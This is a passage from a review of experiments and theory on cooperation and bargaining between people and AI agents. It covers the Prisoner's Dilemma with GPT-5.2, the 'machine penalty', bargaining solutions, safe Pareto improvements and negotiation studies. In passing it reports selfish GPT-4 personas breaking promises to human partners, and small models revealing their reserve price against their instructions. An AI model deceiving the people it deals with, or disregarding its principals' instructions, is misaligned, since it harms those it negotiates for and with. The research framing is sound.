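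The people who couldn't chat often defected on a partner that had opened by cooperating. This looks like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found, but here it scored worse than cooperating. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every match and usually answered defection with defection. Against a partner that does this, always defecting earns about 105 points a match and always cooperating earns 150. Many of these people probably mispredicted GPT-5.2, expecting it either to defect anyway or not to retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask for predictions, so we can't tell which. Some people seem to have learned from experience, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three matches to 52% in the last three.

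### The policies people used

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which policies best fitted people's choices. One of them, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

| Policy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
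| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional policies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

The strategy of always defecting nearly disappeared once people could talk. When they could talk before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and always cooperating with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

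The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same choices until somebody defects. In the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2, only about 16% of rounds came after a defection, so most rounds don't show whether a person would have retaliated or forgiven. The rise in always cooperating compared with human pairs also fell just short of statistical significance.

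### Why later talk added so little

A conversation before play can settle what both sides intend to do. Later conversations help mainly when something has gone wrong, such as when one player has defected and wants to return to cooperation. GPT-5.2 rarely caused such problems. It cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of matches in every group. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 95% of matches with chat before every round and in nearly all matches without chat.

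People's messages fit this account. When people could talk only once, before the match, 21% of their messages to GPT-5.2 set out a rule for the game, such as what they would do if the other side defected, compared with 3% when they could talk before every round. Their messages to other people never contained a threat and were even shorter, typically two words, which is enough to agree to cooperate in the next round.

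Chat in later rounds did help somewhat, by shortening punishments. Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished a defection for an average of 2.4 rounds and often until the end of the match, while people forgave much sooner. With chat before every round, punishments averaged less than one round. But cooperation never broke down in most matches with chat, so shorter punishments could hardly change the overall cooperation rate.

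The comparison with people is less clear. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found that chatting before every round raised cooperation between people by about 11 percentage points over a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the extra chats had no such effect in their experiment because GPT-5.2 was so predictable. Another possible reason is that players in the earlier experiment saw the wrong move one time in ten, so a cooperative partner could appear to have defected, and people had misunderstandings to clear up. In the new experiment, everyone saw the true moves, so these misunderstandings could not arise. The new experiment did not include human pairs who chatted only before the first round and always saw each other's true moves, a group that would separate the two explanations.

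### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did next. With chat before every round, players who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept the promise 98% of the time. Players who threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner then defected. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as a human tendency to keep promises but bluff about punishment.

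The paper's percentages combine messages from both sides, but GPT-5.2 wrote most of the threats and conditional promises. With chat before every round, threats appeared in 33% of all messages but in fewer than 2% of those written by people. People wrote roughly 14 of the 560 or so threats and about 10 of the roughly 520 conditional promises. The finding therefore mainly describes a chatbot that announces a reciprocal policy, nearly always keeps the cooperative part, and often does not punish a defection.

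People could still predict GPT-5.2 well if they intended to cooperate, because its promises were reliable. Its threats were less informative, which would matter more to someone considering defecting. We don't know how often people discovered this, since most never tested a threat.

### Does it matter that people know the partner is a machine?

Talking with a machine can help even when the machine has only a fixed set of phrases, as long as they help the person predict what it will do. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Crandall and colleagues (2018) in which an algorithm that learned over repeated play could also send scripted messages. The messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it close to the level between people.

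According to Karpus and colleagues, however, the algorithm could induce cooperation only while people thought they were playing with another person. They cite Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), who found that cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing with a machine. The title of that paper calls this a "transparency–efficiency tradeoff". A designer could get more cooperation by hiding that the partner is a machine, but that would mean deceiving people. Karpus and colleagues warn that it could also backfire, because people who can't tell humans from machines may start to exploit humans more too.

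The newer experiments suggest that this tradeoff is not fixed. Everyone who played with GPT-5.2 knew what it was, and with chat they cooperated with it at least as much as with people. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, reached a similar result with 1,152 students in China. Their participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. The AI agents all ran on GPT-4 but had three different personas:

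- Cooperative agents aimed to help their partner and almost always cooperated.
- Selfish agents aimed to maximise their own score and usually defected, often after promising to cooperate.
- Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own. They usually cooperated but occasionally broke a promise.

People who knew that their partners were machines cooperated with the fair agents about as much as other participants cooperated with people. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish and the cooperative agents. The pattern was the same when participants knew only that a partner might be a machine or a person.

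All three kinds of agent could hold a good conversation, so talking alone did not remove the penalty. Participants had a new partner each time, but they met several agents with the same persona and could learn what to expect. Those who met cooperative agents were divided over whether other participants would return the agents' cooperation or exploit it. Those who met fair agents generally expected others to cooperate. This expectation was more closely related to how much a person cooperated than any other belief the researchers measured.

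Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents did better because, like people, they sometimes withheld cooperation. This does not show that designers should make AI systems break promises, because the three personas also differed in what they wrote, and the link between occasional broken promises and human cooperation is only a correlation. GPT-5.2 achieved high cooperation while keeping nearly all of its promises, perhaps because it met the same person repeatedly and could respond to a defection in the next round. People could not count on either kind of agent to cooperate regardless of what they themselves did.

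### What would reconcile the findings

The penalty is clearest when a person can gain from a cooperative machine, cannot talk to it and will not meet it again, as was true of the second players in the Trust game. Changing these conditions seems to reduce the penalty, but no single change explains all the results. Repeated play did not prevent the collapse that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found, and conversation did not protect Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents. The participants also differed. They included online workers in 2021 and British students in 2026, and the students had probably used chatbots far more.

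Anwar and Georgalos write that the penalty disappears with communication, but their experiment can't show that there was a penalty without it, because it didn't include pairs of people who could not chat. If such pairs had also cooperated 49% of the time, chat would have helped people cooperate without removing any bias against machines. Dvorak and Fehrler found only 26% cooperation between people without chat, but the unreliable signals in their experiment made cooperation riskier, so the two figures aren't comparable.

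A better test would use one fixed policy for every partner and tell some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a machine. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, or avoid it by having people play the policy from instructions. The test would also vary whether pairs could talk and whether they met once or repeatedly. Before each choice, participants would predict their partner's next move and how their partner would respond to a defection.

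If the penalty comes from mis-prediction, it should shrink as people learn to predict machines accurately, whether through conversation or through play. If it arises because people are more willing to exploit machines, it should persist wherever they gain from doing so, even once their predictions are accurate. It could also grow when people discover that the machine never retaliates.

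## Why can two parties who would both gain from a deal fail to reach one?

GPT-5.2 and the people who chatted with it could easily agree on what cooperation meant, because the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. A negotiation usually has several cooperative outcomes, and each side prefers a different one.

Suppose a shop owner and a supplier's AI agent are choosing between two contracts. Contract A is worth 9 to the owner and 3 to the supplier, while contract B is worth 5 to each. Each side must sign and submit one contract by a deadline without seeing the other's choice. If the two contracts don't match, there is no deal.

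| | Agent signs A | Agent signs B |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner signs A** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Owner signs B** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the standard definition of a bargaining problem as a set of payoff pairs (u₁, u₂) the parties could agree on and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which is (0, 0) here. Both contracts are Pareto-efficient: no available option gives one side more without giving the other less. Efficiency rules out walking away, but it doesn't help the parties choose between A and B.

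### Rules for choosing a deal

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing a deal. In the table below, m₁ and m₂ are the most each side could get from any deal. The last column allows lotteries, in which the parties agree to let chance pick the deal.

| Solution | Rule | Choice between A and B | Choice with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) | A (27 against 25) | 62.5% chance of A, worth (7.5, 3.75) |
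| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Pick the efficient deal where (u₁ − d₁) / (u₂ − d₂) = (m₁ − d₁) / (m₂ − d₂) | Neither fits | About 53% chance of A, worth (7.11, 3.95) |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller of u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ | B (5 against 3) | B |
| Utilitarian | Maximise u₁ + u₂ | A (12 against 10) | A |

The mathematician John Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The chosen deal must be efficient. The rule must treat the parties alike, and the units each side uses to measure its payoffs must not affect the outcome. Removing an option that wasn't chosen must not change the outcome either.

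The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the best it could hope for, which is 79% here. This rule violates Nash's last condition. Suppose a regulator bans any lottery with more than a 62.5% chance of A. Nash's choice stays the same because it is still available. But the most the owner can hope for falls from 9 to 7.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice moves to about (6.43, 4.29). Unlike Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule guarantees that neither side ends up worse off when options are added, provided that the most each side could hope for stays the same.

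The egalitarian rule protects whoever gains less, so it has to compare one side's gains with the other's. If the owner's payoffs were recorded in units twice as large, the payoffs would be (4.5, 3) for contract A and (2.5, 5) for contract B. The egalitarian rule would then choose A instead of B, while Nash's rule would choose A in either case. The utilitarian rule also compares gains between the two sides. Baumann notes that economists don't usually count the utilitarian rule as a bargaining solution, because it can leave one side worse off than having no deal.

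Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers leads to Nash's solution in a different way. The parties take turns to propose a deal, and each rejection delays agreement. Suppose every round of delay cuts the value of any deal by 10%. If the owner goes first, they propose a lottery worth 7.89 to the owner and 3.55 to the supplier. The supplier's agent accepts, because its own best proposal in the next round would be worth 3.95 to the supplier, which is only 3.55 after the delay. As the loss from each round of delay shrinks towards zero, both sides' proposals approach (7.5, 3.75), the Nash solution.

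In this model, the parties reach a deal immediately because each correctly predicts what the other would accept. Under the contract deadline, the two sides may predict each other wrongly and cannot make counter-offers, so they may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

### When both sides insist

If the owner thinks the agent will give in and sign A with probability p, signing A is worth 9p on average and signing B is worth 5(1 − p). The owner should insist on A when p is above 5/14, or about 0.36. If the agent thinks the owner will give in and sign B with probability q, signing B is worth 5q and signing A is worth 3(1 − q). The agent should insist on B when q is above 3/8, or 0.375.

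Suppose the owner and the agent each think there is a 0.4 chance that the other will give in. For the owner, insisting has an expected value of 3.6 and giving in has an expected value of 3. For the agent, the values are 2 and 1.8. Since insisting looks better to each of them, they both insist and get nothing.

Neither side was especially optimistic, since each thought the other would probably insist. The two drivers at the narrow gap also failed to coordinate because they mispredicted each other, but each only had to guess what the other would do. Here, each side can also believe that the contract it insists on is the fair one.

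### Disagreeing about what is fair

The owner can defend A with Nash's rule, and the agent can defend B with the egalitarian rule. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. It occurs when separately trained agents follow different principles for choosing among deals that would benefit everyone. One company might train its negotiating agent to maximise the total gain while another trains its agent to limit inequality, and neither company would discover the clash until the agents met.

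Such clashes arise in lopsided problems like the contracts, where several reasonable rules select different outcomes. In the two-door game, where the person prefers A and the robot prefers B by the same margin, tossing a coin that both can see is an obvious compromise, and every rule that treats the parties alike selects it. A party also can't justify every demand by appealing to fairness. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select the second.

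Two parties can lose the whole gain from a deal over a small disagreement about what is fair. In Baumann's example, one side considers the Nash solution fair and the other prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky. With lotteries over the two contracts, the solutions differ by only 0.39 in the owner's payoff and 0.20 in the supplier's. If each side insists on its own solution, there is no deal, and the owner loses more than 7 and the supplier nearly 4.

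Stastny and colleagues studied the problem with small game-playing agents. One training method gives an agent a cooperative policy that maximises some measure of the group's welfare, and a punishment policy that it switches to when its partner stops cooperating. Another lets an agent account for how its partner will learn. The researchers tested the agents in two games with a single cooperative outcome, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in two lopsided bargaining games.

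In the simpler bargaining game, players repeatedly face a choice much like the one between the contracts, and matching choices earn rewards of (4, 1) or (2, 2). In the other game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. They must step on some coins together to collect them, and these coins give the largest total reward but benefit one player more. Other coins are for a single player, and a rule that limits inequality lets the disadvantaged player take some of them without being punished.

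In the games with one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they followed the same welfare rule, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the coin game, the punishing agents sometimes made things worse by treating a partner as a cheat when it only had a different idea of fairness.

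How badly the two rules clashed also depended on which player followed which rule. On a scale where 0 is a complete failure and 1 is the best result under either rule, one pairing of a total-maximising agent with an inequality-limiting agent scored 0.12. When the two players swapped rules, the score was 0.92, probably because each player's rule then favoured the other player, so neither demanded more than its partner would give.

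These experiments show how the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Every agent knew its partner's exact rewards, which negotiators rarely do. The researchers also discarded training runs in which an agent that was supposed to maximise the total learned the egalitarian outcome instead, so the clash between the two rules was partly by design.

### Flexible agents and the price of flexibility

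As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different fairness rules in different circumstances. In their version, an agent has a list of acceptable rules and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another rule on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules.

Suppose the owner and the agent renew their contract every month and would both accept either rule. If they pick different rules in the first month, each picks again at random, so they have an even chance of matching in the second. They will usually lose only a month or two of business.

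In the coin game, the score of the pair that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when the inequality-limiting agent became flexible, and to 0.91 when the total-maximising agent did instead. In the simpler game, pairs failed only when their lists had no rule in common.

However, a flexible party is easy to exploit. If the owner accepts either contract and the agent accepts only B, they will always end up with B, and the owner will get 5 every month and never 9. Each party therefore has a reason to keep its list short. If both do, they again get nothing.

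Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose the owner's policy is part of an equilibrium on A, and the agent's policy is part of an equilibrium on B. The owner then can't get more than 5. Otherwise, the owner would gain by switching to the policy for A whenever the agent played for B, and B would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the supplier can't get more than 3. A policy that does better than this against a stubborn partner must give up some protection against exploitation. Many policies do much worse than (5, 3) because each side punishes the other.

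### How commitment can secure or destroy a deal

A party can also try to take the choice away from the other side. If the owner signs A, posts it and visibly destroys the only copy of B, the agent can get only 3 or nothing, so it signs A. Schelling pointed out that limiting one's own options in this way can be a strength in bargaining. The tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment in time, believes it is irreversible and has not made one of its own.

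Since the agent could secure B in the same way, both sides have a reason to commit first. If both commit at the same moment, they lose the deal. Announcing a commitment doesn't solve the problem, because each side would claim to be committed whether or not it was.

Two programs can fail to reach a deal even if each can read the other's code before it acts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for clients who prefer different times. An accommodating program accepts the other client's favourite time if the other program's code always demands it, and otherwise demands its own client's favourite. Two accommodating programs therefore demand different times and fail to agree.

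If one client expects the other to use the accommodating program, the best response is a stubborn program that always demands the same meeting time. If both clients reason this way, both submit the stubborn program and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other perfectly, but each client has to choose a program before seeing the other's.

### Making a clash less costly

Parties could agree in advance on what happens if they clash, rather than try to prevent clashes. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules of an interaction that guarantees every party does at least as well as it would have under the original rules, however the parties would have behaved. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022 for people whose representatives play a game on their behalf.

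For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war. They would have to agree on each side's chance of winning the war, but not on who deserves the territory.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' version uses programs that can renegotiate. Applied to the contracts, it works like this:

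1. Each side's program names the contract it would sign by default.
2. If both name the same contract, it goes ahead.
3. If they clash, each program lists replacement outcomes it would accept. Every outcome on the list must be at least as good for both sides as no deal.
4. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. If they don't, there is no deal.

The owner can safely list every outcome worth exactly 3 to the supplier and at least 5 to the owner. The supplier would also get 3 by accepting A, so the agent would get no more from a clash than from giving in. Similarly, the agent can list every outcome worth exactly 5 to the owner and at least 3 to the supplier. The lists overlap at (5, 3). The parties could get these payoffs on average from a lottery with a one-third chance of A, a 40% chance of B, and otherwise no deal.

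If both sides assign a probability of 0.4 to the other giving in, they still clash, but they now get (5, 3) instead of (0, 0). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each side expects to do at least as well by including such a list as by leaving it out. Each is then guaranteed the least it could get from any efficient deal. In general, neither can be guaranteed more, because a more generous list might give the other side a reason to hold out.

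The proof requires each party to be certain that the other's program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It also holds each party's beliefs about the other's program fixed. In practice, a party may behave differently if it expects the fallback when they disagree. With the fallback in place, the owner always gets 5 by signing B, and gets either 9 or 5 by signing A. The owner should therefore insist on A if there is any chance that the agent will give in, whereas before that chance had to exceed 5/14. The agent's threshold for insisting on B also falls, from 3/8 to zero. If both now always insist, the owner always gets 5 and the agent 3. An owner whose agent would previously have accepted A then gets 5 instead of 9, so the improvement is no longer safe.

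### Leaving the incentives alone

Later work tries to keep the parties' incentives unchanged. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies token games. Before a real dispute, the parties agree to play a substitute game in which each writes down a move and both reveal their moves at the same time. They also commit to carrying out a specific real outcome for each combination of moves.

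The substitute must be a rescaled copy of the original, in which each party's payoff is its old one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Rescaling doesn't change any threshold, so a party that would have insisted in the original should insist in the copy. If every payoff in the copy is at least as high as in the original, the parties can accept the copy without agreeing on how the original would have gone.

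In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. They have options that neither would choose alone but that they can commit to together. Doing so changes each payoff to 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so a country that would have got 5 still gets 5, but one that would have got 0 gets 2.

A plain token game can't help with the contracts. Neither A nor B can become better for one side without becoming worse for the other, so the owner's payoffs must stay at 9 and 5, and the supplier's at 3 and 5. For each side, the only rescaling that keeps both payoffs fixed leaves every number unchanged, including the 0 for a clash.

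*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gets around this by letting the parties pay each other. Contract A produces a total of 12 and B produces 10. If both sides pick B in the token game, they can carry out A instead and have the owner pay the supplier 2, which leaves them with (7, 5).

If they clash, they can give contract A a 3/8 chance of going ahead and have the supplier hand over its 3 to the owner whenever A goes ahead, which gives average payoffs of (4.5, 0). The owner's thresholds are unchanged, because each of the owner's payoffs has moved halfway towards 9. The supplier gains nothing, because its payoff of 3 from contract A has to stay fixed, and any rescaling that kept the 3 fixed while raising its 0 would lower its 5.

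The 2026 paper also proposes bringing in an outside bettor, which can help both sides. The two sides commit to carry out A whatever happens in the token game, and to make payments that leave each with what it would have got in the original game. The surplus left over is 0 if both pick A, 2 if both pick B and 12 if they clash. They sell the right to this surplus in advance and split the price equally. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a one in four chance that both pick A, the same chance that both pick B, and an even chance of a clash. The surplus is then worth 6.5 on average, and if the buyer pays that much, each side gains 3.25 whatever they pick.

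| Arrangement | Both pick A | Both pick B | Clash | Owner insists above | Agent insists above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 5/14 | 3/8 |
| Renegotiation | 9, 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Token game with payments | 9, 3 | 7, 5 | 4.5, 0 | 5/14 | 3/8 |
| Token game with outside bettor | 12.25, 6.25 | 8.25, 8.25 | 3.25, 3.25 | 5/14 | 3/8 |

The bettor must not influence how the parties play. The parties would like the bettor to expect a clash, because that raises the price the bettor pays, so they must not commit to being stubborn before the sale. They also shouldn't learn the price until they have played, since each could infer from a high price that the bettor expects the other to insist.

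Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods, except the outside-bettor version, on 50,000 randomly generated games of each of seven sizes. Token games with payments offered safe improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But random payoffs don't resemble those in real disputes, so we can't infer from these frequencies how often a business or government could use the method.

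Other extensions allow more kinds of commitment. In the 2025 paper, parties can also promise not to use certain actions. In the 2026 paper, they can commit to destroying some of their own gains. This sometimes makes a safe improvement possible where a plain token game can't, though only one party then benefits. Another extension, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), studies how to infer safe improvements without first deciding which equilibrium the parties would reach.

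### Could people make such commitments?

A person can't hand over their source code. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original proposal has a related problem, because it asks people to give their representatives different goals, and the other side would have to check that a representative was really following them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider this kind of transparency unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own minds. An AI system is easier to inspect than a mind, but a person negotiating with one would still have to trust whoever inspected it.

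Token games need less transparency, because anyone can check afterwards whether the parties did what the token outcome required. A court could enforce the agreement as a contract, or a party that broke it could lose its reputation. The shop owner and the supplier could plausibly sign such an agreement, but two strangers meeting at a narrow gap could not.

The assumption that people would play the copy as they would the original is harder to accept. Schelling's experiments showed that people coordinate using details the payoffs leave out, such as the name "heads". A token game replaces "contract A" with a mark on paper and changes what happens after a clash. An owner who would have insisted on A out of pride may not feel the same way about the mark. An AI agent may also respond to such changes, as Bin Tareaf's agents did when the experimenter presented the same persona in a different format.

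The parties also need to know each other's payoffs to build the copy, and each may gain by misreporting its own. If the supplier persuaded the owner that it valued B at more than 5, the two would design the wrong game. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the payoffs and leave private information to future work.

Even if all this works, the parties still have to choose among the possible safe improvements, which can restart the bargaining. The token game with payments benefits only the owner, so the agent gains nothing by signing and could refuse in the hope of something better. With an outside bettor, splitting the price equally assumes that an equal split is fair. In the 2026 experiments, allowing payments tended to make it harder to choose among improvements, because the parties could then also argue over how to share the gains.

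A related idea requires only one side to change its representative. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies it to threats. Suppose someone threatens to delete a company's customer records unless the company's AI agent pays. The company could give the agent an equally important goal of protecting a worthless decoy file, and have it respond to threats against the file just as it responds to threats against the records. The threatener loses nothing by targeting the decoy, because the agent pays just as often. If the threatener does target the decoy and carries out the threat, the company loses only that file.

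A commitment never to pay could leave the threatener worse off, whereas the decoy does not. The company also doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is. But the decoy only works if the threatener notices it and believes that the agent really cares about it. Otherwise, the threatener will still target the customer records.

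## How do people and AI systems bargain with each other?

Bargaining theory describes what parties should aim for, but real negotiators also have habits, such as opening low, conceding late or refusing offers they find unfair. Some researchers have people and AI systems play the same game in separate groups and compare their habits. Others have a person bargain directly with an AI system, which is the only way to see whether the two can reach a deal.

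### Trading chips in separate groups

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people in the United States play a trading game in groups of three. Each game uses two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1. Players take turns proposing a trade, three times each, and the other two accept or refuse. Participants played two games and were paid the value their chips gained in one of them. They earned about $12 on average, including a $4 fee.

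Suppose a player values blue chips at $0.20 each and wants to sell five of them. Asking for five green chips would gain the seller $1.50 if someone accepted, and anyone who values blue chips above $0.50 would benefit from accepting. Asking for eight would gain the seller $3, but only someone who values blue chips above $0.80 would benefit. The chance that at least one of the other two players would benefit is about 80% if the seller asks for five and 40% if the seller asks for eight. The seller therefore gains about $1.20 on average from either proposal, but asking for eight fails three times as often.

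The researchers gave the same chips and values to groups of LLM agents, running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that estimates the other players' values, assumes they will accept any trade that benefits them, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It narrows its estimates after each response.

In the three-colour game, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain, and the better LLM agents achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% across the three versions. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave its partner a large share of the gain, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People proposed trades closer to an even split, and other people refused them more often. The Bayesian agents made greedy proposals that often failed.

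These habits might not work when people and AI systems bargain with each other. A person who bargains hard could take most of the gain in a deal with GPT-4o, and might refuse a small gain that a Bayesian agent expects any player to accept. Qian and colleagues could not test either possibility because they never mixed the groups.

### Haggling over a house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared how people and language models negotiated the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. The human results came from an earlier experiment. For each of four small OpenAI models, the researchers ran 100 negotiations between two copies of the model.

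| Buyer and seller | Median price | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 |

The table covers negotiations in ordinary language. When the parties could exchange only numbers, the median prices changed by $500 at most.

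Shah and colleagues describe the anchor both as a party's opening offer and as the central value of a curve fitted to all its offers. The second description must be right, because human buyers are very unlikely to have opened at a higher price than the sellers were asking. The table therefore shows the centre of each side's offers rather than its opening offer.

People settled halfway between the seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum, while two of the models settled at the seller's minimum. When these models played the seller, they often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, and a buyer who knows that price has no reason to pay more.

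The researchers also measured how each side spread out its concessions. Their rigidity index is near 0 when a party concedes steadily throughout and near 1 when it makes its concessions in one short burst. Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. The models scored similarly as sellers, at 0.56 to 0.74, but only 0.008 to 0.39 as buyers.

In a further test, the prompts put one or both sides under more time pressure or gave them a better or worse alternative to a deal. A seller with a good alternative should get a higher price. But when the prompts also described the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was at least $233,800 in all six, compared with $228,500 in the original task, so its prices responded to the prompt but not to which side was in the stronger position.

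Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested four small models from one company, all now superseded, which are too few to support that conclusion. Each model also bargained with a copy of itself, so the best possible result for one copy, $225,000, was the worst for the other.

### When a person faces an AI system

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain over how to divide 100 points. In each of ten rounds, participants bargained with either a new human partner or a GPT-5.4 agent that had no memory of earlier rounds. They knew whether they were facing a person or the AI. The researchers paid them for one randomly chosen round, at 40 yen a point.

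The first player proposes a split. If the second player refuses, the second player makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer, and if the second player refuses again, both get nothing. Delay reduces both players' payoffs, because at each new stage the first player's points are multiplied by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

If both players cared only about points, the first could keep all 100 at the final stage, which would be worth 36 after two delays. The second would have to offer 60 at the middle stage to match that, because 60 × 0.6 is 36. That would leave the second with 40, worth 16 after one delay (40 × 0.4). The first player should therefore open by offering 16, and the second should accept.

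Hardly anyone opened that low. GPT-5.4 offered 40 in 253 of its 260 openings.

| | Two people | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and GPT-5.4, with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 130 | 260 | 260 |
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Deal at the first stage | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| No deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

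In the last column, GPT-5.4's points could count towards another participant's payment. People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other, whether or not another participant could benefit. But they accepted almost every low offer when refusing could cost another person money.

Games between two people ended without a deal more often than games between a person and GPT-5.4, and the difference arose after the first refusal. Players refused the opening offer in 15 games between two people, and 11 of those games ended without a deal. They refused it in 38 games between a person and GPT-5.4 with no beneficiary, but only five of those games ended without a deal.

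GPT-5.4's counteroffers help explain this. After refusing a person's opening offer, GPT-5.4 offered the person 58 points on average and kept 42. The delay reduced the value of those 42 points to about 17, less than it would have got by accepting. People also refused offers when accepting would have earned them more, but their average counteroffer to GPT-5.4 was only 19 points.

People who moved first averaged 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against another person. Much of this gap comes from human pairs that failed to reach a deal, because first movers in the human pairs that reached one also got about 56 points. People who moved second did about equally well against either partner, averaging 36.7 points against GPT-5.4 and 38.0 against a person.

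Before playing, participants expected GPT-5.4 to make more generous opening offers than it did, and deals to take longer than they did. These errors rarely prevented a deal, but participants who overestimated how much people would offer were less willing to accept low offers.

The failure rates come from only 26 participants per condition, who played repeatedly, so a few stubborn people could have caused many of the 11 failures. Fu and colleagues thought too few games went beyond the second stage to analyse separately.

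Other direct experiments have had mixed results. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler game in which one player makes a single offer and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its earnings or came with no explanation. As in Osaka, it mattered whether a person benefited. People gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

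Fu and colleagues also cite Borthakur and colleagues (2025), who found that in a repeated version of this game, people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. In Osaka the pattern was, if anything, the reverse, with people less likely to accept low offers from other people than from GPT-5.4 in the last five rounds. This may be because participants who bargained with people reported more anger and disappointment.

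In *Haggling with a Bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had people act as retailers and bargain with an LLM supplier over the wholesale price and quantity of stock. According to Fu and colleagues, most results resembled those of bargaining between people. The exception was that the LLM supplier obtained higher prices and took more of the gain when retailers bore the cost of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, add that these suppliers behaved stably only when their instructions specified a minimum acceptable profit.

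People may also avoid bargaining with a machine at all. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), participants in an ultimatum game chose their opponent, and Fu and colleagues report that many chose a person over an autonomous AI even when that choice cost them money. This aversion may be weaker now, because the experiment predates ChatGPT, which 86% of the Osaka participants used regularly.

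### What the AI label does on its own

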